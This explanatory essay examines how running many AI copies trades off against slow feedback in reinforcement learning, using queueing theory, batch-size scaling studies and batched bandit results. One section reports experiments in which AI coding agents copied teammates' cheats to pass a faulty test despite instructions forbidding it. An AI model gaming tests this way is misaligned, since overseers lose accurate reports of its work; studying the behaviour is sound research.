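# How far pooled experience from many AI copies can make up for slow feedback

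## How a learning loop works, and what more copies can and cannot change

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The system acts, receives a score for how well things turned out, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever scored higher. Its operator can run many copies at once and send all their results to one shared learner. Ten thousand copies gather as much experience in a day as a single copy would in 27 years. A programmer accepts or rejects a suggested line of code within seconds, but a new price or drug dose may take months to show its effect. More copies can make up for this delay better in some parts of the learning process than in others, which affects how fast AI systems could improve through use.

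Copies of a neural network can pool what they learn because they start with the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts to change the network's behaviour. Each copy can process different data, compute how its weights should change, and contribute that change to an average that all the copies adopt. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton (2023) says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. MIT Sloan quotes him as saying, "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it." The copies Hinton describes learn from existing datasets. A copy that learns by acting has to wait for the world to respond, and averaging weights doesn't shorten that wait.

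### The parts of the loop

A subscription business might use an AI system to answer complaints and want it to learn which answers keep customers. The system's policy is the rule, stored in its weights, that turns what it observes (the complaint, the customer's history) into what it does (an apology, a refund, a discount). Each running instance of the system is a copy, and all copies share one policy. An episode, or trial, is one attempt at the task from first action to final result. Here, an episode starts with the reply to a complaint and ends 90 days later, when the company's records show whether the customer stayed. The reward is the number the learner assigns to the outcome, such as 1 if the customer stayed and 0 if the customer left.

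The learner then updates the policy, using a batch of finished episodes to adjust the weights so that replies with better-than-usual rewards become more likely. Engineers test the new policy and, if they find no new faults, release it to all the copies. Customers see no change until then. One full pass from action through outcome and update to release is called a round.

Most systems in use never complete a learning loop. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the usual language model as a static artifact: its makers train it, release it and discard the experience that accumulates afterwards. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this general approach "train-then-fix". Engineers freeze a policy at release and retrain it when its performance has fallen too far. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, played with a frozen policy. Behdin and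 her co-authors object that many systems still receive a usable reward after release, and cite the ride-hailing company Lyft. In 2021 Lyft began matching drivers with riders using a policy that updated itself from live results, which added more than $30 million to annual revenue. Language models can learn this way too. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the coding company Cursor can release an improved model every five hours.

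A learner can use a late reward only if it can tell which action earned it. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) separates late rewards from late observations and late execution of actions, and stresses that the learner must assign each late reward to the right step. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) describes simulated control tasks in which an agent coped better with rewards delayed by up to 100 time steps than with delayed observations or actions, perhaps because it could still credit the reward to the action behind it. Assigning credit is harder after ninety days of ordinary life, since a customer may have stayed only because a competitor raised its prices. The model below assumes the favourable case, in which every outcome arrives with a reliable link to the action that caused it.

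### Throughput and feedback delay

Throughput is the number of outcomes the whole group of copies delivers per unit of time. Feedback delay is the time between an action and the arrival of its outcome. Adding copies raises throughput but does not change feedback delay.

A simple model keeps the two apart. Let N copies each begin r trials a day. Let an outcome take D days to arrive, and let training, testing and release take another C days. Then:

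- throughput is N·r outcomes a day;
- the number of outcomes still pending at any moment is N·r·D;
- the cycle time, the calendar length of one round, is D + C, so a period of T days holds about T/(D + C) rounds in which each builds on the one before.

The expression for pending outcomes is a case of Little's law, a theorem about queues. *Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) gives it as L = λW, where L is the average number of items in a system in a steady state, λ is the average rate at which they arrive, and W is the average time each spends there. In one of the paper's examples, a chip factory starts 1,000 silicon wafers a day and holds 45,000 unfinished ones, so a wafer takes 45 days on average. The theorem holds regardless of the order in which items are served or how much their individual waiting times vary. In a learning loop, the items are pending trials, which are actions that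 copies have already taken but that the learner can't yet learn from. New trials arrive at a rate of N·r a day, and each stays in the system for D days.

Clinical researchers make the same calculation for patients. Mukherjee and Wason (2025), in *Impact of Endpoint Delay on the Efficiency of Multi Arm Multi Stage*, use "pipeline" patients to mean people who join a trial while its organisers are waiting for earlier patients' results. If patients join at a steady rate, the number in the pipeline is that rate times the delay. In TAILoR, a British trial of a drug against insulin resistance in people with HIV, 379 patients joined over 29 months and each outcome took about six months, so the pipeline held about 78 patients. If the same number had joined within 24 months, the pipeline would have held about 95, but each patient's result would still have taken about six months.

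In this example, 10,000 copies each make 20 trials a day. In a fast loop, the outcome of a trial is known after an hour, and training, testing and release take four hours. In a slow loop, such as one that depends on which customers stay, the outcome is known after 90 days, and training, testing and release take one day.

| | Fast loop, 10,000 copies | Slow loop, 10,000 copies | Slow loop, 20,000 copies |
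|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes per day | 200,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Cycle time | 5 hours | 91 days | 91 days |
| Outcomes pending | about 8,300 | 18 million | 36 million |
| Rounds per year | about 1,750 | 4 | 4 |

Once they are running steadily, both loops with 10,000 copies take in 73 million outcomes a year. The fast loop spreads these over about 1,750 releases, so a bad policy can be replaced within hours. The slow loop gets as many outcomes but can act on them only four times a year. Doubling its copies would add 18 million pending trials without adding rounds, because the number of rounds, T/(D + C), does not depend on the number of copies, N. Halving the feedback delay to 45 days would give about eight rounds a year with the same number of copies.

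### Why frequent updates are not short rounds

An operator of the slow loop doesn't have to wait 90 days between updates. Customers complain every day, so after the first three months outcomes also arrive every day, and the learner can update the policy daily, or 365 times a year. The loop still doesn't learn daily, because each outcome arrives 90 days after the complaint it relates to.

Suppose a copy tries a new kind of reply on 1 January. The outcome arrives on 1 April and can influence a policy that goes out on 2 April. If a copy using that policy tries a further change to the reply the same day, the result can shape behaviour from 2 July. The results of the next two changes can do so from 1 October and 31 December. The updates in between draw on trials that began on other days, each of which is also 90 days old by the time its outcome can be used. Update frequency, which is how often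 something new enters the policy, is therefore different from cycle time, which is how long an action takes to influence the actions that build on it.

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) describes a method, due to Weinberger and Ordentlich, for a learner that must choose at every time step but gets feedback on each choice τ steps late. The method rotates through τ + 1 separate learners, so each one has the result of its last choice before it chooses again and can learn as if there were no delay. With one choice a day and a 90-day delay, the method needs 91 learners, and each chooses about four times a year. The daily choices therefore come from 91 roughly quarterly learning loops running in parallel.

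Weinberger and Ordentlich proved that no arrangement does better than this one in the worst case, where rewards may change in any way and the learner sees, after a delay, what every option would have earned. Under steadier conditions, a learner can do better by combining the results of all 91 streams, and daily updates are then well worth having. If the business updated its policy only once every 91 days, an outcome would wait another 45 days on average before it had any influence. Daily updates remove that second wait, but not the 90 days before it.

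### How much of a round more copies can shorten

The count of T/(D + C) rounds leaves out the time it takes to start enough trials for an update. This is the part of a round that more copies shorten, and computer science has a standard way to calculate how much that speeds up the whole round.

Gene Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, argued that the steps a program must carry out in sequence limit what it can gain from extra processors. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, gives the formula now known by Amdahl's name. If a share s of the original running time is sequential and a share p = 1 − s can be divided among N processors, then

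speedup = 1 / (s + p/N).

As N grows, p/N shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/s, which no number of processors can exceed.

Suppose the subscription business wants 200,000 outcomes for each update and has only 100 copies, each running 20 trials a day. Starting all the trials takes 100 days, and the outcome of the last trial and the release take another 91. Extra copies can't shorten those 91 days, which are 48% of the 191-day round, so adding copies can speed up the round by a factor of at most 2.1. With a hundred times as many copies, all the trials would start in one day and the round would take 92 days. Another hundredfold increase would save less than a day.

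In the fast loop, by contrast, adding copies can increase the number of rounds a year. The figure of 1,750 rounds is based on an update needing no more trials than the copies can start in a few minutes. If each update needed 200,000 outcomes, 10,000 copies would take a whole day to start the trials, each round would last 29 hours, and there would be about 300 rounds a year. Doubling the copies would raise that to about 515. More copies increase the number of rounds as long as collecting the trials takes up most of the cycle, but stop doing so once the feedback delay takes up most of it.

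Amdahl's formula assumes a problem of fixed size, but Gustafson thought people with a bigger computer rarely run the old problem faster and instead run a bigger problem in the same time. At Sandia National Laboratories, Gustafson and colleagues had a machine with 1,024 processors and three physics programs whose sequential share was under one percent. When they let the size of the problem grow with the machine, it did between 1,016 and 1,021 times the work of one processor. A learning loop can use extra copies in the same way. The business can test 500 kinds of reply in a quarter instead of five, or measure the effect of each more exactly. For some purposes that is the gain that matters, but the business still gets only four rounds of feedback a year.

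### Independent trials and dependent trials

According to course notes on parallel computing from TU Delft, a program that takes 100 seconds on one processor will run ten times faster on ten if its parts are completely independent of one another. What extra copies can do for a learner likewise depends on whether the parts of the learning process are independent.

Suppose the business wants to compare 50 wordings of an apology by trying each on 200 customers. Trying one wording doesn't require the result for another, so all 10,000 trials can run in parallel. One copy would need 500 days to start them all. Ten thousand copies would start them in little more than an hour, so the full comparison would be ready after 90 days instead of 590.

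Other trials have serial dependence, meaning that nobody can choose a useful next trial until an earlier result is known. For example, the best apology may turn out to work only on long-standing customers. A trial of what works on the rest can then begin on day 91 at the earliest. Ten such questions in a row take ten rounds, or two and a half years, with any number of copies. An operator can sometimes guess ahead and start the follow-up to every likely answer at once, but many of those trials will turn out to be pointless.

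Medical trials already face this limit. *A Bayesian adaptive design for biomarker trials with linked treatments* (Wason, Abraham and colleagues, 2015) proposes a cancer trial that steers new patients towards the treatments that have worked best so far. Each patient's outcome takes six months. The paper points out that if such a trial enrolled everyone within six months, it could not adapt at all, because every patient would be assigned a treatment before the first result came in. The trial could still show which treatment was better, but its own patients would not benefit from that result.

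Mukherjee and Wason found that a trial designed to drop failing treatments partway through typically loses more than half of its expected saving in patients once the outcome delay exceeds a third of the recruitment period. Mukherjee, Wason and a colleague had earlier found, for a similar design, that a trial with interim checks still finishes sooner, on average, than one without them. Fast recruitment therefore uses extra patients without delaying the answer. An operator of AI copies whose trials cost almost nothing can accept the equivalent waste, but still has to wait for one result before choosing the trial that depends on it.

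## How much one update gains from more outcomes

When a result takes 90 days to arrive, an operator gets about four rounds of feedback a year, however many copies are running. Extra copies can still help by supplying more outcomes for each update. An update based on 100,000 outcomes should change the policy in a better direction than one based on 100, so fewer updates should be needed. Researchers have measured this reduction, mostly in training runs with fast feedback, and found that it is large at first but that adding more outcomes per update eventually stops helping.

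### Why averaging helps, and why it stops helping

Suppose one apology keeps 80% of complaining customers and another keeps 82%. With 100 trials of each, chance typically shifts the measured difference by about 5.5 percentage points, so the worse apology will often look better. With 10,000 trials of each, the typical error is about half a point, and the better apology will nearly always score higher. A million trials of each would cut the error to a twentieth of a point, but that would rarely change which apology the business chooses.

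A learner that trains a neural network makes this kind of comparison for millions of weights at once. From each outcome it computes a gradient, which estimates how a small change in each weight would affect the reward. The gradient from a single outcome is mostly noise, so the learner averages the gradients across a batch. If the outcomes are independent, the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the batch size, and its typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size. A hundred times as many outcomes therefore cut the typical error to a tenth.

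Even a perfect gradient is reliable only near the current weights, because the slope changes as the weights move. Beyond a certain point, a longer step in the same direction makes the policy worse. The learner then has to measure the slope again using outcomes from the new policy, which no batch collected under the old policy contains. This serial dependence comes from the learning method itself, and in a slow loop every new measurement adds another feedback delay.

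### A formula for the number of updates

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out where the gain fades. They approximated the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, by a quadratic curve around the current weights. They then calculated how much one step of the best possible length would reduce the loss if the gradient came from B examples:

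improvement per update = maximum improvement / (1 + Bnoise/B)

Bnoise is the gradient noise scale. In its simplest form, it is the variance of single-example gradients, summed over all the weights, divided by the squared length of the true gradient. It is large when gradients vary a lot between examples and their average is small.

If each update achieves less than the maximum, the learner needs more updates. The number needed to reach a chosen level of performance is

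K(B) = Kmin(1 + Bcrit/B)

Here Kmin is the number of updates needed with an unlimited batch, and Bcrit is the critical batch size. The theory predicts that Bcrit roughly equals the noise scale averaged over the training run. A learner whose batch equals Bcrit needs twice the minimum number of updates. Doubling the batch almost halves the number of updates when the batch is well below Bcrit, but saves very few when it is well above. The total number of outcomes used is B × K(B), or Kmin(B + Bcrit), which grows with the batch.

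Suppose a task has a Kmin of 100 and a Bcrit of 8,000, and each update takes a week because its outcomes must come from the policy released the week before.

| Outcomes per update | Updates needed | Outcomes used in total | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 900,000 | 17 years |
| 8,000 | 200 | 1.6 million | 3.8 years |
| 80,000 | 110 | 8.8 million | 2.1 years |
| Unlimited | 100 | Unlimited | 1.9 years |

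Going from 1,000 to 8,000 outcomes per update saves more than 13 years. Going from 8,000 to 80,000 saves another 90 weeks but uses 5.5 times as many outcomes in total. Any increases beyond that can save at most ten more weeks altogether.

The formula has the same form as Amdahl's law. For a learner that starts with 1,000 outcomes per update, 100 of the 900 updates are the sequential part, which larger batches can't remove, so larger batches can speed up learning at most ninefold. The subscription business with 10,000 copies would already be close to that limit on such a task. If it used one day's 200,000 outcomes for each update, it would need 104 updates, and doubling its copies would reduce that to 102. To learn much faster, it would have to shorten the wait for each update or reduce Kmin, for instance by starting from a better policy or using a learning method that gets further with each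 update.

### How large the critical batch can be

The value of extra copies depends heavily on Bcrit, the largest useful batch, which varies widely between tasks. When McCandlish and his co-authors tested their theory on eight tasks in 2018, Bcrit ranged from about 20 images, for a small network that compresses and reconstructs pictures, to millions of observations, for the video game Dota 2. The noise scale predicted Bcrit to within about a factor of ten. Bcrit typically grew tenfold or more during a training run, because the true gradient shrinks as a model improves while the noise stays roughly the same, so the learner needs more examples to find the right direction.

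The noise scale for the full five-against-five game of Dota 2 was at least 10 million observations. McCandlish and colleagues suspected that the variety of situations in the game made the gradients so noisy, and they expected noisy gradients in any task with rare rewards or long episodes. Many tasks with slow feedback fit that description, so learners may be able to use very large batches on them. A high noise scale means that a learner needs many copies to get the number of updates down to Kmin, but it doesn't reduce Kmin itself.

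A later experiment on the same game showed a smaller gain than the noise scale had suggested. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions in 2019. The team increased the batch eightfold, from 123,000 to 983,000 time steps, which cut the number of updates needed to reach a given level of skill by a factor of about 2.5. They had hoped for a speedup proportional to the batch size. A full training run took two months with the larger batch, and they estimated that it would have taken five with the smaller one. By the formula, their result implies a critical batch of only about 270,000 time steps. However, they took the measurement early in training, when critical batches tend to be small, and they did not retune the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, for each batch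 size.

In other settings the noise scale has underestimated the critical batch. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites work by Merrill and colleagues in which the simplified noise scale was too low by orders of magnitude for language models trained to predict text. *OpenGNS* (2026), a collection of noise measurements, gives critical batches of up to a million tokens (word fragments) for GPT-style language models, but only hundreds of images for image generators. To know how many copies are worth running, an operator has to measure the critical batch on the task itself.

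Longer tasks also tend to need larger batches. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, prove that if the total reward is bounded, an upper limit on the gradient noise grows in proportion to the number of actions in an episode. They also compared two common training methods, one that waits for the final result of each episode and one that adds a critic, a second network that predicts how the episode will turn out. The critic reduces noise but introduces its own errors. In a simulated pendulum swing-up task with episodes of five actions, the method without a critic beat the one that relied most on its critic at every batch size tested, from four episodes upwards. With episodes of 200 actions, it did better only once batches reached about 65,000 episodes per update.

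The critic's errors limit how accurate an update can be, however many outcomes it uses. Wei and colleagues measure this accuracy by the cosine of the angle between the update and the best direction, which is 1 for a perfect match. The cosine's expected value is about c/√(1 + ν/B), where ν is the noise scale, B is the batch size and c is the value that an unlimited batch would give. c is 1 for an unbiased method and lower for a method with a systematic error. With a systematic error, the updates converge on a wrong direction as the batch grows.

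### Two experiments with language models

In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (August 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent tested how far larger batches speed up reinforcement learning for a language model. They trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on 4,853 maths problems. Each update used a batch of 64 to 4,096 problems. The model wrote eight responses to each problem, and a program checked the answers. All runs used the same hardware. The team raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, a common rule for the optimiser they used. They counted what each run needed to score about 77% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

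| Problems per update | Responses per update | Updates | Responses used | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 512 | 200 | 102,400 | 13.6 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 120 | 122,880 | 11.9 |
| 256 | 2,048 | 60 | 122,880 | 9.5 |
| 512 | 4,096 | 30 | 122,880 | 8.8 |
| 1,024 | 8,192 | 15 | 122,880 | 8.4 |
| 2,048 | 16,384 | 12 | 196,608 | 14.7 |
| 4,096 | 32,768 | 6 | 196,608 | 14.0 |

From 128 to 1,024 problems, each doubling of the batch halved the number of updates needed and left the number of responses unchanged, so the model learned as much from each response at 1,024 problems as at 128. At 2,048 problems, the run needed 60% more responses. These counts are approximate because the team tested the model only at intervals, but the gradients also changed at about the same batch size. Their average size fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the batch size up to 1,024 problems, as expected when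 noise dominates, and fell more slowly in the largest batches.

The best batch size cut training time by 29%, from 11.9 hours to 8.4, by making fuller use of the same chips. A chip that generates text spends much of its time loading the model's weights from memory, and one load can serve many responses. The gain also depended on the learning rate. When the team doubled the batch from 128 to 256 problems but kept the learning rate the same, the model needed 67% more responses and training took 16.9 hours, longer than with the smaller batch. A second training method, tested on maths, science and logic questions, showed a similar pattern. Learning per response stayed steady from 256 to 2,048 responses per update and fell at 4,096.

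*Two Clocks* (Li, Quan and colleagues, October 2026) found an earlier limit in a much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on maths problems in batches of 512 to 8,192 responses. The researchers split each batch into eight parts and took a separate step on each, as many developers do to get more out of responses that take a lot of compute to generate. They also used the square-root rule, but repeated the comparison at three base learning rates. As the learning rate rose tenfold, the critical batch fell from about 9,300 responses to 4,000 and then to 1,900. At the highest rate, the model needed 2.3 times as many responses to reach 15% accuracy in batches of 4,096 as in batches of 512.

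Noise can't explain this, since the noise scale in these runs was above 60,000 responses. *Two Clocks* attributes the effect to curvature, the rate at which the slope changes as the weights move. Under the square-root rule, a batch eight times as large takes one-eighth as many steps, each going eight times as far in the average direction of improvement, so the distance covered per response is the same. But the loss from overshooting grows with the square of the step, so one long step loses 64 times as much as one short step, or eight times as much as the eight short steps it replaces. A higher learning rate makes every step longer, so this loss becomes significant at a smaller batch size.

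The critical batch in these experiments therefore depended partly on how the researchers set the learning rate. The 2018 theory assumes the best learning rate for each batch size, and its critical batch does not depend on the rate. An operator who tunes the rate carefully may be able to use larger batches than *Two Clocks* suggests. The evidence for the curvature account also comes from its predictions rather than direct measurement, because measuring curvature in models of this size takes a lot of compute. *Two Clocks* estimated the critical batches from pairs of batch sizes, with one or two runs per setting, and tested only one family of models on maths.

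Training with large batches also collapsed in fewer rounds when the researchers switched off clipping, a safeguard that ignores parts of an update once the policy has moved too far from the one that produced the data. The collapse came after 30,000 to 50,000 responses whether the batch was large or small. That took 81 rounds in one run with 512 responses per batch, and seven to ten rounds with 4,096. If each round lasted a week, an operator would have had a year and a half to notice the problem with the small batch and less than three months with the large one. With clipping on, training with the large batch did not collapse during the experiment at its normal learning rates.

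### From checked answers to slow outcomes

Both studies used rewards that a program could check almost at once, so applying their results to outcomes that take months is an inference. A maths answer is right or wrong, whereas a customer may stay or leave for reasons unrelated to the reply. That extra noise should raise the critical batch size and make additional copies useful.

Slow feedback also weakens the case for stopping at the critical batch. In the Tencent runs, 4,096 problems per update took more hours than 1,024 because the model had to write more responses. If each update had to wait a week for its outcomes, computing time would hardly matter, and the run with 1,024 problems per update would take 15 weeks, compared with six for the run with 4,096. An operator who could run enough copies would choose the larger batch and accept the wasted responses, though the six updates would still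 have to happen in sequence.

Some slow judgements don't have to delay every round. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, trained models at Meta to detect posts that break the company's rules. Going from a few hundred expert labels to a few thousand usually takes several months. But whether a post breaks the rules does not depend on what the model does, so the researchers could collect labels once and use them to score every new version of the model. On one task, at a setting where 90% of its flags were correct, the model caught 18% of violations with a batch size of 128, 81% with 1,024, and 85% with either 2,048 or 4,096. The subscription business can't reuse its outcomes this way, because whether a customer stays depends partly on the reply.

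### Why copies are not independent samples

The calculations so far count every outcome as a separate piece of evidence. McCandlish and colleagues note that the variance of a gradient is inversely proportional to the batch size only if the examples are independent. Outcomes from copies of one system often aren't independent, because the copies share a policy and so make the same mistakes and leave the same options untried. The copies may also work in the same market at the same time. If a competitor cuts its prices, thousands of customers may leave for a reason unrelated to the replies they received.

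Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size. If n outcomes have the same variance and every pair has correlation ρ, their average is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent outcomes. A correlation of 0.01 sounds negligible, since it can arise when a shared influence accounts for only 1% of the variation between outcomes. Yet 10,000 outcomes with that correlation count as about 99 independent ones. A hundred outcomes count as 50 and a thousand as 91. A million count as just under 100, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ. Beyond the first thousand or so, extra copies add almost nothing.

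Collecting outcomes over a longer period can add information that more copies can't. Suppose the shared influence is a weekly event, such as a holiday or a price cut, and each week's event is unrelated to the last. Ten thousand outcomes collected in one week count as 99 independent ones, while the same number spread evenly over ten weeks count as about 910. Spreading copies across countries or types of customer can provide some of this benefit without the wait, if those groups don't share the same events. Variety also protects against a policy that fits the peculiarities of one setting, such as the quirks of the single robot it was trained on.

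In the worst case, correlation between outcomes could cancel most of the benefit of a large batch. In the worked example, with a Kmin of 100 and a Bcrit of 8,000, training on batches of 10,000 independent outcomes would take 180 updates. If correlation made each batch equivalent to only 99 independent outcomes, it would take about 8,200. This assumes that the shared influence distorts every part of the gradient equally, which is unlikely.

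A well-designed comparison removes much of the problem. If the business assigns two apologies at random within the same week, a competitor's price cut affects both groups, and subtracting one result from the other removes most of its effect. The training method in the main Tencent experiment similarly compares each response with the average of the others written for the same problem. The researchers found that 16 responses to each problem worked about as well as eight responses to twice as many problems, so drawing more outcomes from the same problem did no visible harm there. But a comparison cannot remove an influence that changes which option is better. If discounts work only while a competitor's sale is on, every copy that tests them during the sale will give the same misleading answer.

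### When copies change one another's results

A tactic that works for one copy can also fail when thousands use it, a problem statisticians call interference. Suppose a few copies offer a free month to customers who threaten to cancel, and most of those customers stay. The business then tells every copy to make the offer. Customers hear about it and start threatening to cancel to get the free month. The trial correctly measured the offer's value while it was rare, but the business needed to know its value when everyone could get it. Interference can also hide a good idea, since a service that becomes more useful as more people join may look worthless in a small trial.

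More copies make a trial more precise but don't correct this error. To measure the effect at full scale, the business could make the offer to everyone in some regions and to no one in others. It would then be comparing perhaps 40 regions instead of 10,000 customers, so it would lose most of the extra sample. If it skips the regional trial, it learns the full-scale effect only from the full release, which takes another 90 days. Interference can therefore add a round to the schedule even when the first trial was large enough to leave almost no random error.

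Copies can also influence one another directly. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether AI agents pick up cheating from their teammates, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code specifically to pass the test and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. In the main experiments, all on one OpenAI model, 7% of agents working alone cheated. The rate was 94% among agents who saw a shared record showing that an automatic check had accepted a teammate's cheat, and 4% among those who saw only honest work.

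In a larger test, Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the previous work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent began cheating to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The experiments with planted records are stronger evidence of cause than this network test, because Vaid controlled what each agent saw and could change a single label at a time.

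The effect had limits. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, and it reported the faulty test every time. In the networks, warnings from honest agents held the cheating rate after three rounds to 12%, rather than 30%. When the agents moved to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the experiments do not show how readily other habits spread.

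These agents' weights never changed, so the cheating spread entirely through what they could read. A learner that treated the 256 results as independent would overestimate how much evidence it had. If the faulty check also supplied the reward, the update would reinforce the cheat, and a larger batch would only make it do so more consistently. Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats would have lasting effects if they entered a model's training data. An operator can keep results more independent by preventing copies from reading one another's work during a trial, but the copies then can't share useful discoveries until the next update.

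## How many rounds are needed to find the best of several options

The subscription business could test its 50 wordings of an apology in one round, since those trials are independent. It could also use several smaller rounds, dropping wordings that do badly early on and giving later trials to the ones that might be best. Researchers have worked out fairly exactly how many extra trials are needed when there is one fewer round.

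Researchers call the underlying problem the multi-armed bandit, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. A learner repeatedly picks one of n options and receives a random reward. Each option has its own fixed average reward. *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration* (Tuynman and Degenne, 2025) traces the model to a 1933 paper by Thompson on improving medical trials.

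Sometimes the goal is only to identify the best option in as few trials as possible. When the rewards earned during the trials also matter, researchers measure performance by regret, the expected reward lost by not choosing the best option every time. If the best wording keeps 82% of customers and the business sends 1,000 customers a wording that keeps 77%, its regret is 50 customers.

### How elimination saves trials

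To tell apart two options whose average rewards differ by Δ, a learner needs roughly 1/Δ² trials of each. Suppose the best of the 50 wordings keeps 82% of customers, one keeps 81%, eight keep 77% and forty keep 62%. The 20-point gap shows up after about 25 trials of each wording, the five-point gap after 400, and the one-point gap after 10,000. The business can drop wordings as soon as their gap shows:

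| Round | Wordings tested | Trials of each so far | New trials | Wordings dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 1,250 | The 40 that keep 62% |
| 2 | 10 | 400 | 3,750 | The eight that keep 77% |
| 3 | 2 | 10,000 | 19,200 | The one that keeps 81% |

The three rounds use 24,200 trials. A single round would have to try every wording 10,000 times, which takes 500,000 trials.

The number of copies determines which plan finishes sooner. With 100 copies running 20 trials a day each, the single round takes 341 days, 250 of them spent starting trials, and the three rounds take 285 days. With 10,000 copies, the single round takes 94 days and the three rounds take 273. Extra copies can therefore replace rounds in this kind of problem, but the single round needs about 20 times as many trials.

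The business in this example knew the gaps in advance. *Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Hillel, Koren and colleagues, 2013) describes an elimination method that works without knowing them. In round r, the learner sets a tolerance of 2^−r, which halves each round. It tries every remaining option often enough to measure its average to within half the tolerance, then drops every option that trails the leader by more than the tolerance. Halving the tolerance roughly quadruples the trials each surviving option needs. After about 1 + log₂(1/ε) rounds, every option left is very likely to be within ε of the best.

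Elimination saves trials only if some options are clearly bad. If all 50 wordings were within a point of one another, each would need about 10,000 trials and elimination would save little. Hillel and colleagues note that testing all options equally is already close to the best plan if the guarantee must cover every possible set of options. *On the Power of Adaptivity for ε-Best Arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (2026) similarly finds that, for several families of options that share features, such as a discount or a tone of voice, adapting to results reduces the worst-case number of trials by only a logarithmic factor.

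### What an exchange of results is worth

Hillel and colleagues studied how much k cooperating learners gain if they seldom share results. Each learner sees its own results at once but sees the others' only when they all exchange messages. The gain, or speed-up, is the number of trials a lone learner would need divided by the number each cooperating learner needs, and it equals k when they share constantly.

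A single exchange at the end gives a speed-up of about √k, or 100 for 10,000 learners. Each learner examines a random subset of the options, which comes to 60 each with 10,000 learners and 1,000 options. It spends half its trials finding the best of its 60 and the other half measuring that option more precisely. At least 200 learners should then name the true best option, and the method considers only options that more than 100 learners name. A simple majority vote wouldn't achieve this speed-up, because each learner would need enough trials to probably be right on its own.

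No method can do much better than √k with one exchange. The proof uses a case where two good options with slightly different rewards are hidden among many worthless ones. A learner with few trials rarely comes across either good option, and one that does has few trials left to compare them. With an earlier exchange, all the other learners would have known where to look.

With R exchanges, the elimination method gives a speed-up of about ε^(2/R)·k. The tolerance is multiplied by ε^(1/R) in each round instead of being halved. When R is small, these steps are large, and the learners may give an option up to ε^(−2/R) times as many trials as they needed to rule it out.

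Tao, Zhang and Zhou (2019), in *Collaborative Learning with Limited Interaction*, found a better trade-off for learners that must give their best answer by a known deadline. Their method achieves about k^((R−1)/R) in R rounds, where R rounds contain R − 1 exchanges. For 10,000 learners and an accuracy of one percentage point (ε = 0.01), the two formulas give:

| Exchanges | Speed-up, elimination (Hillel and colleagues) | Speed-up, known deadline (Tao, Zhang and Zhou) |
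|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 460 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| 10 | 4,000 | 4,300 |

Both formulas leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so the table shows how the speed-up grows with more exchanges but doesn't predict its exact size. Up to those factors, elimination reaches the full speed-up of k after about eight exchanges, so the 4,000 in the last row already counts as full.

Hillel and colleagues had left open whether two exchanges could beat a speed-up of √k whatever the value of ε. They can with the deadline method, whose speed-up doesn't depend on ε. For an accuracy of a tenth of a point, the elimination formula gives a speed-up of only 10 for two exchanges, while the deadline formula still gives 460.

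Tao, Zhang and Zhou also proved that their trade-off is nearly the best possible. With k learners, any method that comes close to the full speed-up needs on the order of ln k / ln ln k rounds, and theirs needs about ln k. These expressions are about 4 and 9 for 10,000 learners, and about 5 and 14 for a million. An operator with a hundred times as many copies can therefore use nearly all of them with only a few more rounds. If a learner must reach a set level of confidence but has no deadline, the number of rounds it needs grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the two best options.

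### When nobody sees a result until the round ends

These learners have trouble communicating. Tao, Zhang and Zhou mention robots exploring the deep sea or Mars, which see their own results at once but use a lot of energy to report them. Copies that answer complaints can message each other easily, but they have to wait 90 days for results to share.

The √k method doesn't work under these conditions, because it requires each learner to adapt to its own results before the exchange. Elimination still works, because the learners try all the remaining options equally often within a round.

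In the batched bandit problem, the learner chooses all of a round's trials in advance and sees the results together at the end. It has less information than learners who see their own results during a round but seldom communicate, so any minimum number of rounds proved for those learners also applies to it. *Communication-Efficient Collaborative Regret Minimization in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) gives such a minimum. To cut regret by more than a logarithmic factor, k learners making T trials each need at least log(kT)/log k rounds. For 10,000 learners making 100,000 trials each, the minimum is three rounds.

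The number of rounds needed to match a learner with instant feedback depends on which kind of regret the operator cares about. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) gives bounds for both kinds, where T is now the total number of trials and B is the number of rounds.

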